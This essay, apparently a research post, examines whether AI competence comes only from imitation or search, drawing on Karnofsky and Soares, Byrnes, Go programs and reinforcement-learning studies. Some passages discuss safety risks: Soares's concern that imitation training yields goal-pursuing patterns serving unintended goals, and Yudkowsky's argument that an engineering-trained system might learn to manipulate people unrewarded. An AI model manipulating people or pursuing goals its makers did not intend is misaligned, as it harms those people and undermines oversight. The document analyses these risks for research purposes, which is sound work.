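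This is too stark, because texts vary in how much of the working they show. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts. But in a forum thread about a broken program, someone often tries a fix, reports that it didn't work and tries another. That is search in the narrow sense, or close to it, and a model can copy it from the text. It seems better to ask in how much detail the imitation follows the original. A model trained on lab notebooks could learn many of the steps between a question and its answer, but one trained only on abstracts would have to supply all of those steps itself.

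### Imitating a researcher called Alice

Holden Karnofsky and Nate Soares considered what would happen if imitation went as well as possible. They discussed whether an AI could learn to do original alignment research without becoming dangerous, and Karnofsky (2023) summarised the exchange, with Soares's approval, in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Karnofsky deliberately chose a training method close to pure copying. A model with about 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3 first learns to predict text, and is then trained with around ten episodes of reinforcement learning to act exactly as a particular researcher would.

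They called the researcher Alice, and had her study a neural network by working out what its individual neurons do. In Soares's account, the model imitating her first learns shallow patterns, such as that her favourite colour is blue and that when she finishes with one neuron she starts on another. This sort of imitation might let it analyse 1,000 neurons much as people have analysed ten. But once Alice has decoded every neuron, she will have to decide what to do with the results, and neither her plan nor her previous steps determine that.

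Soares thought one of two things would then happen. The model might have learned the general patterns people fall back on when they're stuck, such as asking what the work is for, gathering knowledge useful for many purposes, and finding and removing obstacles. It could have learned these from everyone in its training data, since people pursue goals in almost everything they do. Otherwise it would fail by what Karnofsky calls "ambling around", perhaps decoding the first neuron again or writing many words that bring it no closer to the next important step.

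Soares therefore thought that copying original research requires copying the search as well. He worried about the patterns that get the model unstuck because they serve almost any goal, including goals nobody intended. He was about 85% confident that training like this would be dangerous. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. They agreed that a completely faithful copy of a well-meaning researcher should be safe.

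They both assumed that predicting text would somehow give the model the ability to do original research, then asked what the model would have to contain, so neither was offering evidence that imitation can produce such research. Karnofsky admitted that the assumption felt unrealistic for the kind of training common at the time. Soares's choice between success and ambling also leaves out partial success. Copiers can combine steps that no single demonstrator combined, so the model might get Alice past her difficulty with a step borrowed from a biologist. That would work for some of her difficulties, and probably less well the further she got from anything people had done before.

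A commenter on Karnofsky's summary thought the bottleneck in research was finding the useful partial pictures of a problem among exponentially many possible ones, after which replacing the wrong parts goes fairly quickly. The commenter took Soares to think the bottleneck was noticing that one's picture is wrong and letting go of it. If the commenter is right, a model could copy all of Alice's good habits and still be slow at research, because it would still have to find a better idea after abandoning a bad one.

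### Learning that takes months

Alice also gains concepts as she works, so a copy of her from the first day lacks some that she has by the time she decodes the last neuron. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems don't have it. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation can't provide it.

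AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing program, started from random weights and improved by playing against itself, with an update rule that kept changing the weights. Suppose somebody trains a second network to predict AlphaZero's moves in recorded games. The copy may play nearly as well as AlphaZero did in those games, but it has no update rule of its own, so it would not improve over another million games as AlphaZero could.

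Byrnes argues that recording a learner's whole career would not let an imitator keep improving as the learner did. He imagines an imitator watching a deep Q network, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, as it learns Breakout over a million steps, from random moves to expert play. The imitator's weights are then fixed, and it plays on by repeatedly predicting the next move. Byrnes says that even over ten million more moves, it would not keep improving to the point of doing things its teacher never did.

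An imitator can copy only the procedures it can represent. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the learning algorithm the teacher was running, and run it too. A real imitator is usually a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its weights stop changing once training ends. It would have to reproduce, in the temporary numbers it computes while reading, what the teacher achieved by changing its own weights millions of times. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run it, and anyone who does that is no longer doing imitation learning.

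Byrnes applies this to people too. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of introductory category theory, because its training data includes plenty of writing by people at that stage. But it can't imitate the way Joe learns well enough to match someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data. A group of brilliant people sealed off from the world for a hundred years would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes doubts that a group of language models with fixed weights would. Over a single minute the models might keep up, since people don't form many new concepts in a minute.

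If this is right, how much of a problem solver one can copy depends on how long the solving takes. An afternoon of trying fixes fits into a text that a model can read and continue, but a decade of forming concepts doesn't. This also explains why imitation, one of the two answers in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, works only up to a point. One reply to that post was that reinforcement learning is a growing share of model training, so a limit on imitation matters less and less for the models in use. Byrnes treats whether imitation has a limit and how much that limit matters for current models as separate questions.

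### Notes, long contexts and the linear algebra test

The most persistent objection in the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* was that a model can learn without changing its weights. It can write notes to itself, such as where to look first when a certain bug recurs, and read them later. A transformer also stores intermediate results for every token in its context, the text it is currently processing, and uses them to compute the next token. One commenter argued that these stored results could substitute for updated weights.

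Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicted that the model would be unable to answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, because each sentence in them connects concepts the model lacks to other concepts it lacks. A student who spends weeks on the same books learns as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model's weights don't change as it reads, so it has to interpret the books with the same prior knowledge for every token it writes. On this view, writing notes doesn't help the model, because the notes rely on the same missing concepts.

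The dispute is partly about the order in which a transformer computes. It passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and results from a late layer can't go back to an earlier one. Another commenter worked out that a transformer can therefore carry out only about as many learning steps in a row as it has layers, however long its context. Eigenvectors make little sense to someone who doesn't yet understand matrix multiplication, and a subject with a long chain of such dependencies could need more steps than the transformer has layers.

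The objector replied that writing gets around this limit, because a conclusion from the last layer becomes a word that the first layer reads next. That is true, and writing a thousand tokens gives the model a thousand passes through its layers. But each pass can send information back to the first layer only through the token it produces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most about 17 bits, while the network works with thousands of numbers at each layer. The objector thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to notice when one hadn't worked and try another. This process might be messy and very inefficient, as the human invention of linear algebra was.

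*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a training scheme of this sort. The scheme scores a model on how well it does later tasks with the help of its own notes, and penalises long notes so that they still fit in the context. The author hadn't yet tried it. Even if the scheme works, it wouldn't refute Byrnes's claim about imitation, because it rewards notes for their results rather than for resembling anyone's notes.

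A different commenter objected that ten years earlier the same reasoning would have ruled out a model that can do programming work in unfamiliar code that takes an expert eight hours. Byrnes replied that this needn't involve learning. He said a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do the work by recombining familiar pieces. He may well be right, but this defence could explain almost any success, because one can always say afterwards that the pieces were familiar. The linear algebra experiment, which Byrnes said nobody had run, avoids this problem by removing the pieces in advance.

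Some commenters blamed the transformer rather than imitation. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, could in principle store another learner's weights in that memory and update them as the learner would. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle, but thought that no practical amount of training would produce such a network and that it would be enormously slow to run.

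One commenter tried a small version, using AI to write the code. A recurrent network learned to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm favours machines that have paid well so far, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. In training, the network saw only the first 50 steps of each run. When the commenter ran it for 100 steps, it kept learning which machines were best, so imitation alone had produced a search that continued past the steps it was trained on. This search was very easy to copy, because the algorithm needs to store only two numbers for each machine, while a deep Q network changes a vast number of weights.

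Published attempts to do this at larger scale are hard to interpret. A commenter pointed to *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a network imitates the learning history of a reinforcement learner and then seems to learn faster than its teacher did. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss and then beating it in two, which he said shows that you learned how to beat the boss rather than how to learn. The commenter conceded that one of the graphs didn't show what they had thought, but still believed that the imitator could adapt to new tasks. Byrnes proposed an easy test, which is to train the imitator on a recording that stops well before the teacher has finished improving and see whether it goes on to find strategies that were never in the recording.

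## Is there a third source?

A single competence that came from neither copying nor search would refute the claim that these are the only sources. There are several candidates. People calculate answers, engineers build machines from parts they understand, models learn to predict the weather, and brains are good at some things that nothing trained them to do. In each case, a defender of the claim can reply that the copying or search happened earlier or was done by someone else.

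The strength of that reply depends on what "search" means. In the narrow sense, search includes only what the system does while it works on the problem, but the broad sense also includes the system's history.

### Calculation

Suppose two loaves and three rolls cost £13, and four loaves and one roll cost £11. To find the prices, a customer can double the first order, which makes four loaves and six rolls for £26, and then subtract the second order. That leaves five rolls for £15, so a roll costs £3 and a loaf costs £2. The customer never tries a wrong price. In Simonton's terms, every step is fully sighted, because the customer knows beforehand that it will help.

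Newell and Simon counted this sort of algebra as search. They pictured problem solving as a tree. If each step has B possible continuations and the solution takes D steps, the tree has Bᴰ branches. For a solution of twenty steps, that is about a million branches with two continuations per step, but a single branch with one. They admitted that algebra might seem an unusual, "even pathological" example of search.

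Calculation could also open the lock with twenty dials. Suppose someone tells the thief that the code is the first 20 digits of the square root of 2. Johnson (2015), in *Square Roots via Newton's Method*, describes an old way to find them. Start with any positive guess x and replace it with

½(x + 2/x)

If a guess x for √2 is too big, then 2/x is too small, and the average of the two is closer to √2. Starting from 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142157. Once a guess is close, a relative error of δ shrinks to about δ²/2 in the next round, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each time. After five rounds the thief has 24 correct digits and can dial 14142135623730950488, which would have taken about 110 tries by listening for clicks.

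The thief calculates each guess from the one before and never compares one guess with another. This looks more like search than the bread prices do, because the guesses get better, but the procedure resembles the heat-seeking missile, which corrects a single course until it reaches its target.

The thief still needed 66 bits of information about the code. The words "the square root of 2" supplied them, since only one code fits that description and the thief could work it out by arithmetic. This is a problem for step 3 of the argument for the two-way claim, which allowed information to come only from demonstrators and from trying outputs, because whoever told the thief about the square root of 2 may never have worked out its digits.

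A defender will ask where the method came from. Johnson traces it back at least to the Babylonians, around 1000 BCE, and mentions a tablet that gives the square root of 2 to about six decimal digits. The thief presumably copied the method from a book, so copying played a part. Whoever first found the method may have tried various procedures and kept this one. Or they may have noticed that the answer must lie between a number that is too big and one that is too small. In that case, the defender has to count noticing as search, as Kaplan and Simon did with insight.

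The method's origin matters for a complete history of the competence, but much less for understanding what the thief is doing now, because a person doing this sum weighs no options, however the Babylonians found the method. So calculation is an exception in the narrow sense, but probably not in the broad sense, since people have spent thousands of years keeping the methods that work and forgetting the others.

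Its reach is also limited. Newell and Simon thought that theorem proving could seldom avoid tree search. They contrasted it with linear programming, which covers problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements. Linear programming may take a lot of computation, but every step is progress. For many hard new problems, nobody knows a procedure like that, and finding one, if one exists, could itself take a lot of trying.

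Recognition can also replace search. Newell and Simon reported that chess grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, while some chess programs of the 1970s examined a million or more. They estimated that a master might need to know about 50,000 patterns, each linked to suitable moves. The defender's reply is stronger here than for the square root, because masters learn these patterns from years of playing and studying other people's games rather than deriving them from the rules.

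### Design

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) treats search and design as rival ways of engineering. In search, engineers specify a measure of success and run a process that evaluates many possible products, as machine learning does. In design, they build a product from materials they understand.

Flint's main example is a program that puts whole numbers in order. Someone who needs one and has never heard of the theory of sorting could train a network on as many examples as they liked, or write the program themselves. If they thought about what "in order" means, they might notice that the smallest number has to come first. The program could then find the smallest number, move it to the front, and do the same with the rest.

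Sorting ten different numbers this way takes 45 comparisons between pairs, whereas there are 3,628,800 possible orders. The programmer can also see that the method will work on a list of any length, because each round puts one more number in its final place. Tests alone can't show that about the network, because they only cover lists up to some length. Flint cares about this because lives might depend on the sorting.

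Flint describes design as alternating between construction, which puts existing pieces together, and factorization, which divides the result into parts that have simple and accurate descriptions. People can then use those parts to build bigger things without thinking about their insides. For example, a person building a shed knows that the timber is strong, won't bend, and can be cut to any length, and doesn't need to know anything about the sawmill.

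The obvious reply is that real designers try things all the time. Flint's own account includes writing and running code to find out what a server sends back, because the documentation doesn't cover everything. Flint also warns against planning all the parts before building anything, since nobody can picture a complicated product well enough in advance.

*Everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization* lists ways to design something like a bridge, from least to most work. The engineer can take the first solution that looks workable, choose a good option at each level of detail before moving to the next, work out several complete designs and compare them, or, in the extreme case, examine every possible design. An engineer who works out both a cantilever bridge and a suspension bridge and then picks one is searching in the narrow sense, while one who builds the first bridge that looks as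 if it will stand up is not.

The defender can add that factorization helps because it shortens the search, since an engineer who can test each part separately is like the thief who can solve one dial at a time. This describes a lot of engineering well, but not the builder who looks up the strength of the timber and calculates how thick a beam has to be.

Gabora (2013) criticizes Campbell's theory and objects to treating creative work as selection among variants at all. Using Picasso's *Guernica* as an example, Gabora argues that each sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next one. The sketches aren't all judged by the same criteria, so the artist can't select among them as natural selection does among the members of a generation. Programmers, similarly, often learn what they want only when they see the first version. This is a good objection to calling such work search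 in the narrow sense. But it is still search in the broad sense, because the artist keeps some things and drops others, and the broad sense doesn't require the criteria to stay fixed.

*Where do you get your capabilities from?* replies that a program's ability comes from its programmer. This fits the sorting program, whose author could have sorted the numbers by hand. It fits less well when the program outdoes its author. Few people could work out a thousand digits of the square root of 2 by hand in an afternoon, but many could write a short program that does it in a fraction of a second. These programmers supply an understanding of the problem, and the program turns it into a competence they don't have.

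Design therefore seems to be a mixture rather than a separate source. Designers calculate where they know enough, copy where somebody has already made a suitable part, and try things where they don't know enough. Design has also contributed less than training to what recent AI can do. tailcalled points out that useful tasks are too numerous and complicated for programmers to handle one by one. Flint observes that nobody knows how to design a program that tells cats from dogs, although a search can find one.

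### Prediction of the world

A model can learn from records in which nobody is doing anything clever. Suppose it was 10 degrees in the morning and 16 in the afternoon on one day, 12 and 17 on the next, and 14 and 21 on the third. To predict the afternoon from the morning, a forecaster can fit the straight line

afternoon = a + b × morning

that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The values of a and b come from two equations:

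3a + 36b = 54
36a + 440b = 658

The 3 is the number of days, and 36 and 54 are the totals of the morning and afternoon temperatures. The 440 is the total of the squared morning temperatures, and the 658 is the total of each morning's temperature multiplied by that afternoon's. Elimination, the method that gave the price of bread, gives b = 1.25 and a = 3. If it is 16 degrees tomorrow morning, a temperature not in the morning records, the line predicts 23 in the afternoon.

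This is a very small competence, and three days of data are too few to trust, but it is hard to classify as copying or search. The weather doesn't demonstrate forecasting. The forecaster didn't try one line after another, and the line has never acted on anything, so the results of its actions can't have shaped it. Its information about the weather came from thermometer readings.

AlphaFold 2, a scientific model that DeepMind unveiled in 2020, learned from records on a far larger scale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Training brought its predictions closer to shapes that experimenters had measured. It can also predict a protein's shape when nobody has measured it, which is a new problem by the definition used in this debate.

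The model passes its draft of the shape through the network several times to improve it, much as the thief improved each guess at the square root. The standard version also runs five trained networks and ranks their answers by confidence score. This ranking is a search in the narrow sense, but it covers only five candidates and can't explain why all five are usually sensible.

Yudkowsky found this result partly surprising. In the log of his discussion with Ngo, he recalled that some people in 2008 had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He had been confident that it could, but said he couldn't have predicted that a system well below human general intelligence would do it by 2021. He also granted that an AI would lack an important feature of active science if it worked only from observations it hadn't helped produce, such as Ngo's example of a file of particle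 collider results. He still thought that training might happen to produce an active scientist, if that were a simple way to make the predictions.

One way to fit prediction into the claim that copying and search are the only sources is to say that its competence came from the people who wrote the training program. tailcalled suggests something like this, expecting that as people understand such learning better, they may come to see it as a form of ordinary programming. tailcalled already thinks that way about principal component analysis, a standard technique that summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. But the forecaster supplied only the method for fitting a line. The method didn't contain the fact that afternoons were warmer than mornings, and the forecaster needn't have known it.

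The other way is to say that training is itself a search. A reader disputed this in the comments on *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, arguing that consequentialism only uses world models and doesn't produce them. In tailcalled's post, someone moves a chair to sit on it, but wouldn't have moved it if they had expected it to break. Their model of the chair helps them choose what to do. If the chair then breaks, they have to correct the model, which the reader held is a different kind of step. A learning system usually makes that correction by a fixed calculation from what happened, rather than by listing possible corrections, comparing them and picking one.

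tailcalled mostly agreed, but mentioned systems with "intrinsic curiosity". Such a system might train several models to predict the same thing and treat their disagreements as signs that something is missing. Reinforcement learning sends it to places where the models disagree, and ordinary prediction then learns from what it finds there. So search can decide which observations a system makes, which is much of what experimenters do, but the system still learns from them in the same way as the forecaster does.

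They never settled the general point, partly because tailcalled didn't think consequentialism requires comparing alternatives. The reader was surprised that an agent could count as consequentialist without ever considering an alternative, but understood how a search can end up as "solving algebraicly" without checking any values. The forecaster found the straight line this way. It fits the three days of records better than any other line, though the forecaster never looked at another one.

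AlphaFold 2 is harder to judge because no formula gives the best values for its weights. Training approaches them in many small steps, each calculated from the current errors. Cziko and tailcalled disagree about whether this process, gradient descent, counts as keeping what works. The straight line is therefore the clearer exception, because fitting it did not involve keeping some variants and dropping others. Anyone who defends copying and search as the only sources has to go back to the invention of the fitting method to find search in the line's history.

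AlphaFold 2 also uses related proteins from other species. When two positions in the chain tend to change together, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape, because natural selection removed many of the variants in which the two no longer fitted together. Some of the model's information therefore comes from a search that has been running for billions of years. A weather model has no such help, because the weather isn't a product of selection.

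Predicting what will happen is also a different problem from deciding what to do. Someone who wants a protein with a particular shape has to work backward from the shape to a chain of amino acids. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, since each amino acid can be one of 20 kinds. They could propose chains, have a world model predict the shapes and keep the closest match, but this is a search that uses the model as a quick test.

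A network can also learn from the same records to predict a chain from a shape, instead of a shape from a chain. Protein designers use networks of this sort. The network can produce a single chain without comparing it with others, although designers usually generate many and test them. How well it works on an unusual shape depends on how similar that shape is to the ones in the records.

Yudkowsky doubted that prediction would go much further than this. He told Ngo that if designing tiny machines out of proteins took only the kind of thinking needed to predict how proteins fold, people could perhaps do it safely with the next version of AlphaFold, but he didn't believe they could. His doubt is about how far prediction extends, though, and even one hard problem solved by prediction alone would count against the claim that copying and search are the only sources of competence.

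### By-products

Natural selection never rewarded anyone for running a nuclear reactor. It rewarded chipping flint handaxes and scheming against rivals, and the genes that helped with those things also happened to produce brains that can build power plants. Yudkowsky used this example on 8 September 2021, after Ngo asked how much reward a system that designs tiny machines would get from starting to model humans, as opposed to getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky thinks asking how much an ability would be rewarded is the wrong way to predict whether a system will have it.

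Yudkowsky suggested how this might have happened. Early humans became somewhat more intelligent, possibly because well-made handaxes attracted mates. Outwitting other humans became very useful at some point, and that requires a model of how they think. A brain that can model another human can also model itself, and he thought this self-reflection did a lot to make human intelligence general. Throughout this process, evolution kept selecting for surviving offspring on the same savannah.

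Evolution is especially likely to have side effects of this kind because it builds new things from whatever is already there. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky gives the example of empathy. People predict what others will do partly by using their own brains to pretend to be them. A small addition to this ability makes people feel some of what they imagine the other person feeling, so they wince when a rock lands on someone else's foot. Feeling this helps them work out which favours others would like.

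The genome is also too small to contain many finished skills. Yudkowsky estimated that it holds about 750 megabytes, of which 90% is junk, and that a tenth of the rest describes how to wire a brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with 100 trillion connections. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from learning, and a general way of learning can be applied to problems that no ancestor faced.

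Ngo thought this limited what the example shows about AI. He replied that skill at making handaxes leads to skill at building power plants only if each generation has to relearn everything, as humans do. Training stores what a network learns directly in its weights, so there is less pressure to find general methods. A network could therefore, in principle, learn engineering without learning much else.

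That may well make by-products less common in AI, but it doesn't get rid of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that a system trained only to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because nearly everything about driving them is the same. He also recalled that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing code, had shown that learning to predict 27 × 18 is quite close to learning to predict the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. He had been about to say that it wouldn't be surprising if a language model learned only the first. The model that worked out a composer's birthplace from two experts' facts is a similar case.

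A reader of *Where do you get your capabilities from?* described a deliberate version. Someone builds a simulation of moving objects and trains an agent to reach random goals in it. The builder only has to get the basic laws of motion right, and doesn't need to have thought about conservation of energy or centripetal force. The agent may come to rely on both because they help it reach its goals.

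The defender can fairly reply that the people who built the first reactors had learned physics from others and done many experiments, so they both copied and searched. Evolution accidentally gave them the ability to do this. Building nuclear power plants is therefore a good example of a competence that nothing selected for, but it still arose through search.

Driving a blue car is harder to attribute to copying or search. No one demonstrated it, training never rewarded it, and the system needn't compare options on the road. The defender can still say that the ability came from search, because training kept what worked on red cars. But search in the broad sense means keeping what leads to a result, and this definition doesn't specify whether that must be the result in question. If it must, driving a blue car is an exception. If success at anything counts, every by-product comes from search,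 but the claim is trivial again.

By-products make the claim that competence comes only from copying or search less informative. Saying that an ability "came from search" suggests that the search was for that ability. A by-product comes from a search for something else, so a complete list of what the search rewarded wouldn't include it. The example is also awkward for Yudkowsky's critics, since he used it to argue that a system trained to do engineering might learn to manipulate people without being rewarded for it. By-products also make it harder to be sure that a system has only the abilities its makers wanted.

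### What survives

| Candidate | Narrow sense: does the system copy the answer or compare several? | Broad sense: did copying or some earlier selection produce the competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | No, so it is an exception. | Probably, because people copy methods that earlier people kept for working. |
| Design | Often, but not where the designer knows enough to calculate. | Yes, in its parts, its methods and usually its testing. |
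| Prediction of the world | Not necessarily. Fitting a line and using it involve neither. | Doubtful for a line fitted by formula. For a large network, it depends on whether gradient descent counts. |
| By-products | Not always. The driver of the blue car may do neither. | Only if selection for a different ability counts. |

The claim that copying and search are the only sources of competence at new problems is false in the narrow sense. In the broad sense, a defender can defend it against nearly every example, but often only by pointing to a search that happened long ago or was for something else. Even that doesn't work for the straight line, unless the defender counts the history of the method and ignores the thermometer.

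A narrower claim is easier to defend. Suppose a system reliably solves a hard problem that nobody has solved, and neither its existing methods nor the records it learned from lead straight to the answer. Then it must have tried things and used the results. This is close to Newell and Simon's view that a system faces a large search only when its knowledge runs out. The narrower claim allows for calculation, prediction, and by-products that were already in place when the problem came up.

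The narrower claim leaves open which problems lie beyond a system's knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks the strawberry problem does, but someone who expects more from calculation and prediction could accept the claim and still disagree with him about that problem. To test the claim, researchers would have to list the system's methods beforehand, give it a problem those methods can't solve, and see whether it tries alternatives. Writing that list would be difficult because a trained network may have methods nobody meant to give it.

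## How did AI systems reach solutions that nobody had?

Researchers can rarely list all the knowledge a trained system has before it is given a new problem. They can come close for DeepMind's programs that play the board game Go, because DeepMind published what it gave each program at the start and how training changed it. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so no program can examine every possible sequence of moves.

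### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, began by copying people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. One network learned from 30 million positions in games between strong players on an internet server, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning then improved a copy of this network through games against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned from self-play games to estimate who was winning. During a match AlphaGo also searched, following promising sequences of moves and judging the positions they led to.

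The improved network beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games. But AlphaGo as a whole played better when it used the imitator to choose which moves to examine. Silver, Huang and colleagues thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. Language models later showed a similar pattern.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. A player that only imitated people would almost never have made that move. AlphaGo's search explored it despite the low probability and rated the resulting positions highly.

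AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor, copied no one. DeepMind gave it the rules, a search procedure and a network with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search uses these to explore 1,600 continuations, returning more often to moves that turn out well. The share of the search that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p. The program picks its move from π, plays the game to the end and records the result z. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

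(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The second term is the penalty from imitation learning, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. Suppose the network gives a move a 5% chance, but the search keeps finding good continuations and spends 70% of its effort there. Training pulls the 5% towards 70%. In the next game the network suggests that move at once, so the search can look further ahead.

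After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that a larger version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. But its rating without search was still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Search during training had produced a network that could play at a professional level without search, and search during games made it much stronger.

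DeepMind also trained a network of the same kind on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and came to favor some that people hadn't played. This is a very clear case of new competence from search. It depended on exact rules, quick practice games and an indisputable score, and few other problems have all three.

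### One try and many tries

Language models start out more like AlphaGo than AlphaGo Zero, because they first learn to copy people. Many then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this second stage adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

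The researchers used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose there are ten problems. A trained model always solves six of them and never solves the other four, so its pass@k is 60% for every k. Its base model has a 10% chance per try on nine of the problems and no chance on the tenth. Its chance of solving each of the nine at least once in k tries is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, so its average score is 9% with one try, 59% with ten, 62% with eleven and almost 90% with a hundred. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, although the base model can solve more of the problems given enough tries.

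Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 tries. In one training run, the single-try success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

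Lucky guesses could have produced some of this, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest questions in a set of school-level problems. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, at least one solution was sound. The base model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained one, though they checked only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was "bounded by" the base models.

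Yue and colleagues showed that a searcher with a good test can get many of the same solutions from a copier without further training. Someone who samples 128 solutions and checks them is searching in the narrow sense, and the base model supplies the candidates. Reinforcement learning does that searching earlier and stores the results in the weights, much as AlphaGo Zero's training did. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning discovers nothing, although people often read it that way.

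The number of tries also matters. A thief who guesses at random will open the lock with twenty dials given enough tries, but nobody would say that the thief could open it all along. Yue and colleagues made the same point about random strings of tokens, and answered that 128 or 1,024 tries is a practical number. That is fair for their problems, but it leaves open whether a base model could already solve a problem if it would produce the solution only once in a billion tries.

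Copying did extend the range of solvable problems. A model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many tries each was given. The solutions were new only to the smaller model, so this result is compatible with the view that only search produces anything new. DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of what the smaller model learned from it had come from search.

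### When every attempt fails

A short calculation shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay near what a model can already do. Suppose a useful step appears in 1% of a model's attempts at a problem. Attempts with the step succeed half the time, and attempts without it succeed 10% of the time. The step then appears in about 5% of successful attempts. If each round of training made the model copy its successful attempts, the share of attempts with the step would rise from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% over four rounds.

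Kong and colleagues derive the general rule that if a step appears in a share p of attempts and raises the chance of success by Δ, its share among successful attempts is higher by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)Δ, which is zero when p is zero.

The same thing happens to whole solutions. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training weights each attempt by

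(r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With two successes in eight attempts, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every r equals the average, every weight is zero, and the problem teaches the model nothing. Yudkowsky had made a related remark in his exchange with Shah, during an argument about safety, when he said that one can't apply reinforcement learning without any good examples.

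Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to get around this. They sampled 256 solutions per problem to find the problems each model could barely solve or just failed to solve. A teacher wrote out solutions to twenty of these, and the model learned to imitate them, which gave the reinforcement learning that followed something to reward. They ran this cycle three times on each of five models. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose 9.8 points above the base models' average, whereas reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by 0.5 points.

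A better score can have the same effect without a teacher. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured markings. They also invented a programming language for the solutions, so that no model could have seen a solution before. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never succeeded in 128 tries, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

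Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, and almost no program passed every test. But when they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model succeeded just often enough to learn. For about 450 training steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

The base model failed 128 times on each of 100 test puzzles, and training brought it to near-perfect performance. Its true success rate before training could still have been as high as about one in 4,000, so a defender of Yue and colleagues could say that it might have solved a puzzle eventually. A rate that low is not competence in any useful sense. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work on ProRL, a longer and more carefully controlled form of reinforcement learning, which widened the range of solvable problems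 on letter puzzles that the base model did badly on. Yue and colleagues had tested models after the shorter training that was common at the time, and left open whether longer training would change their result.

### New combinations and new strategies

Even when reinforcement learning does give a model a new ability, that ability may be a combination of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, such as f and g. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one operation after another. The model learned to handle pairs of operations it had never seen together, as well as chains of more than two. The skill carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Training the model to predict text from the same data produced none of these abilities.

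Yuan and colleagues argue in a post about the work that the pessimistic results come from tests on which the base model already does well if given enough tries. Such tests leave little room for improvement, so they can't show much about new skills.

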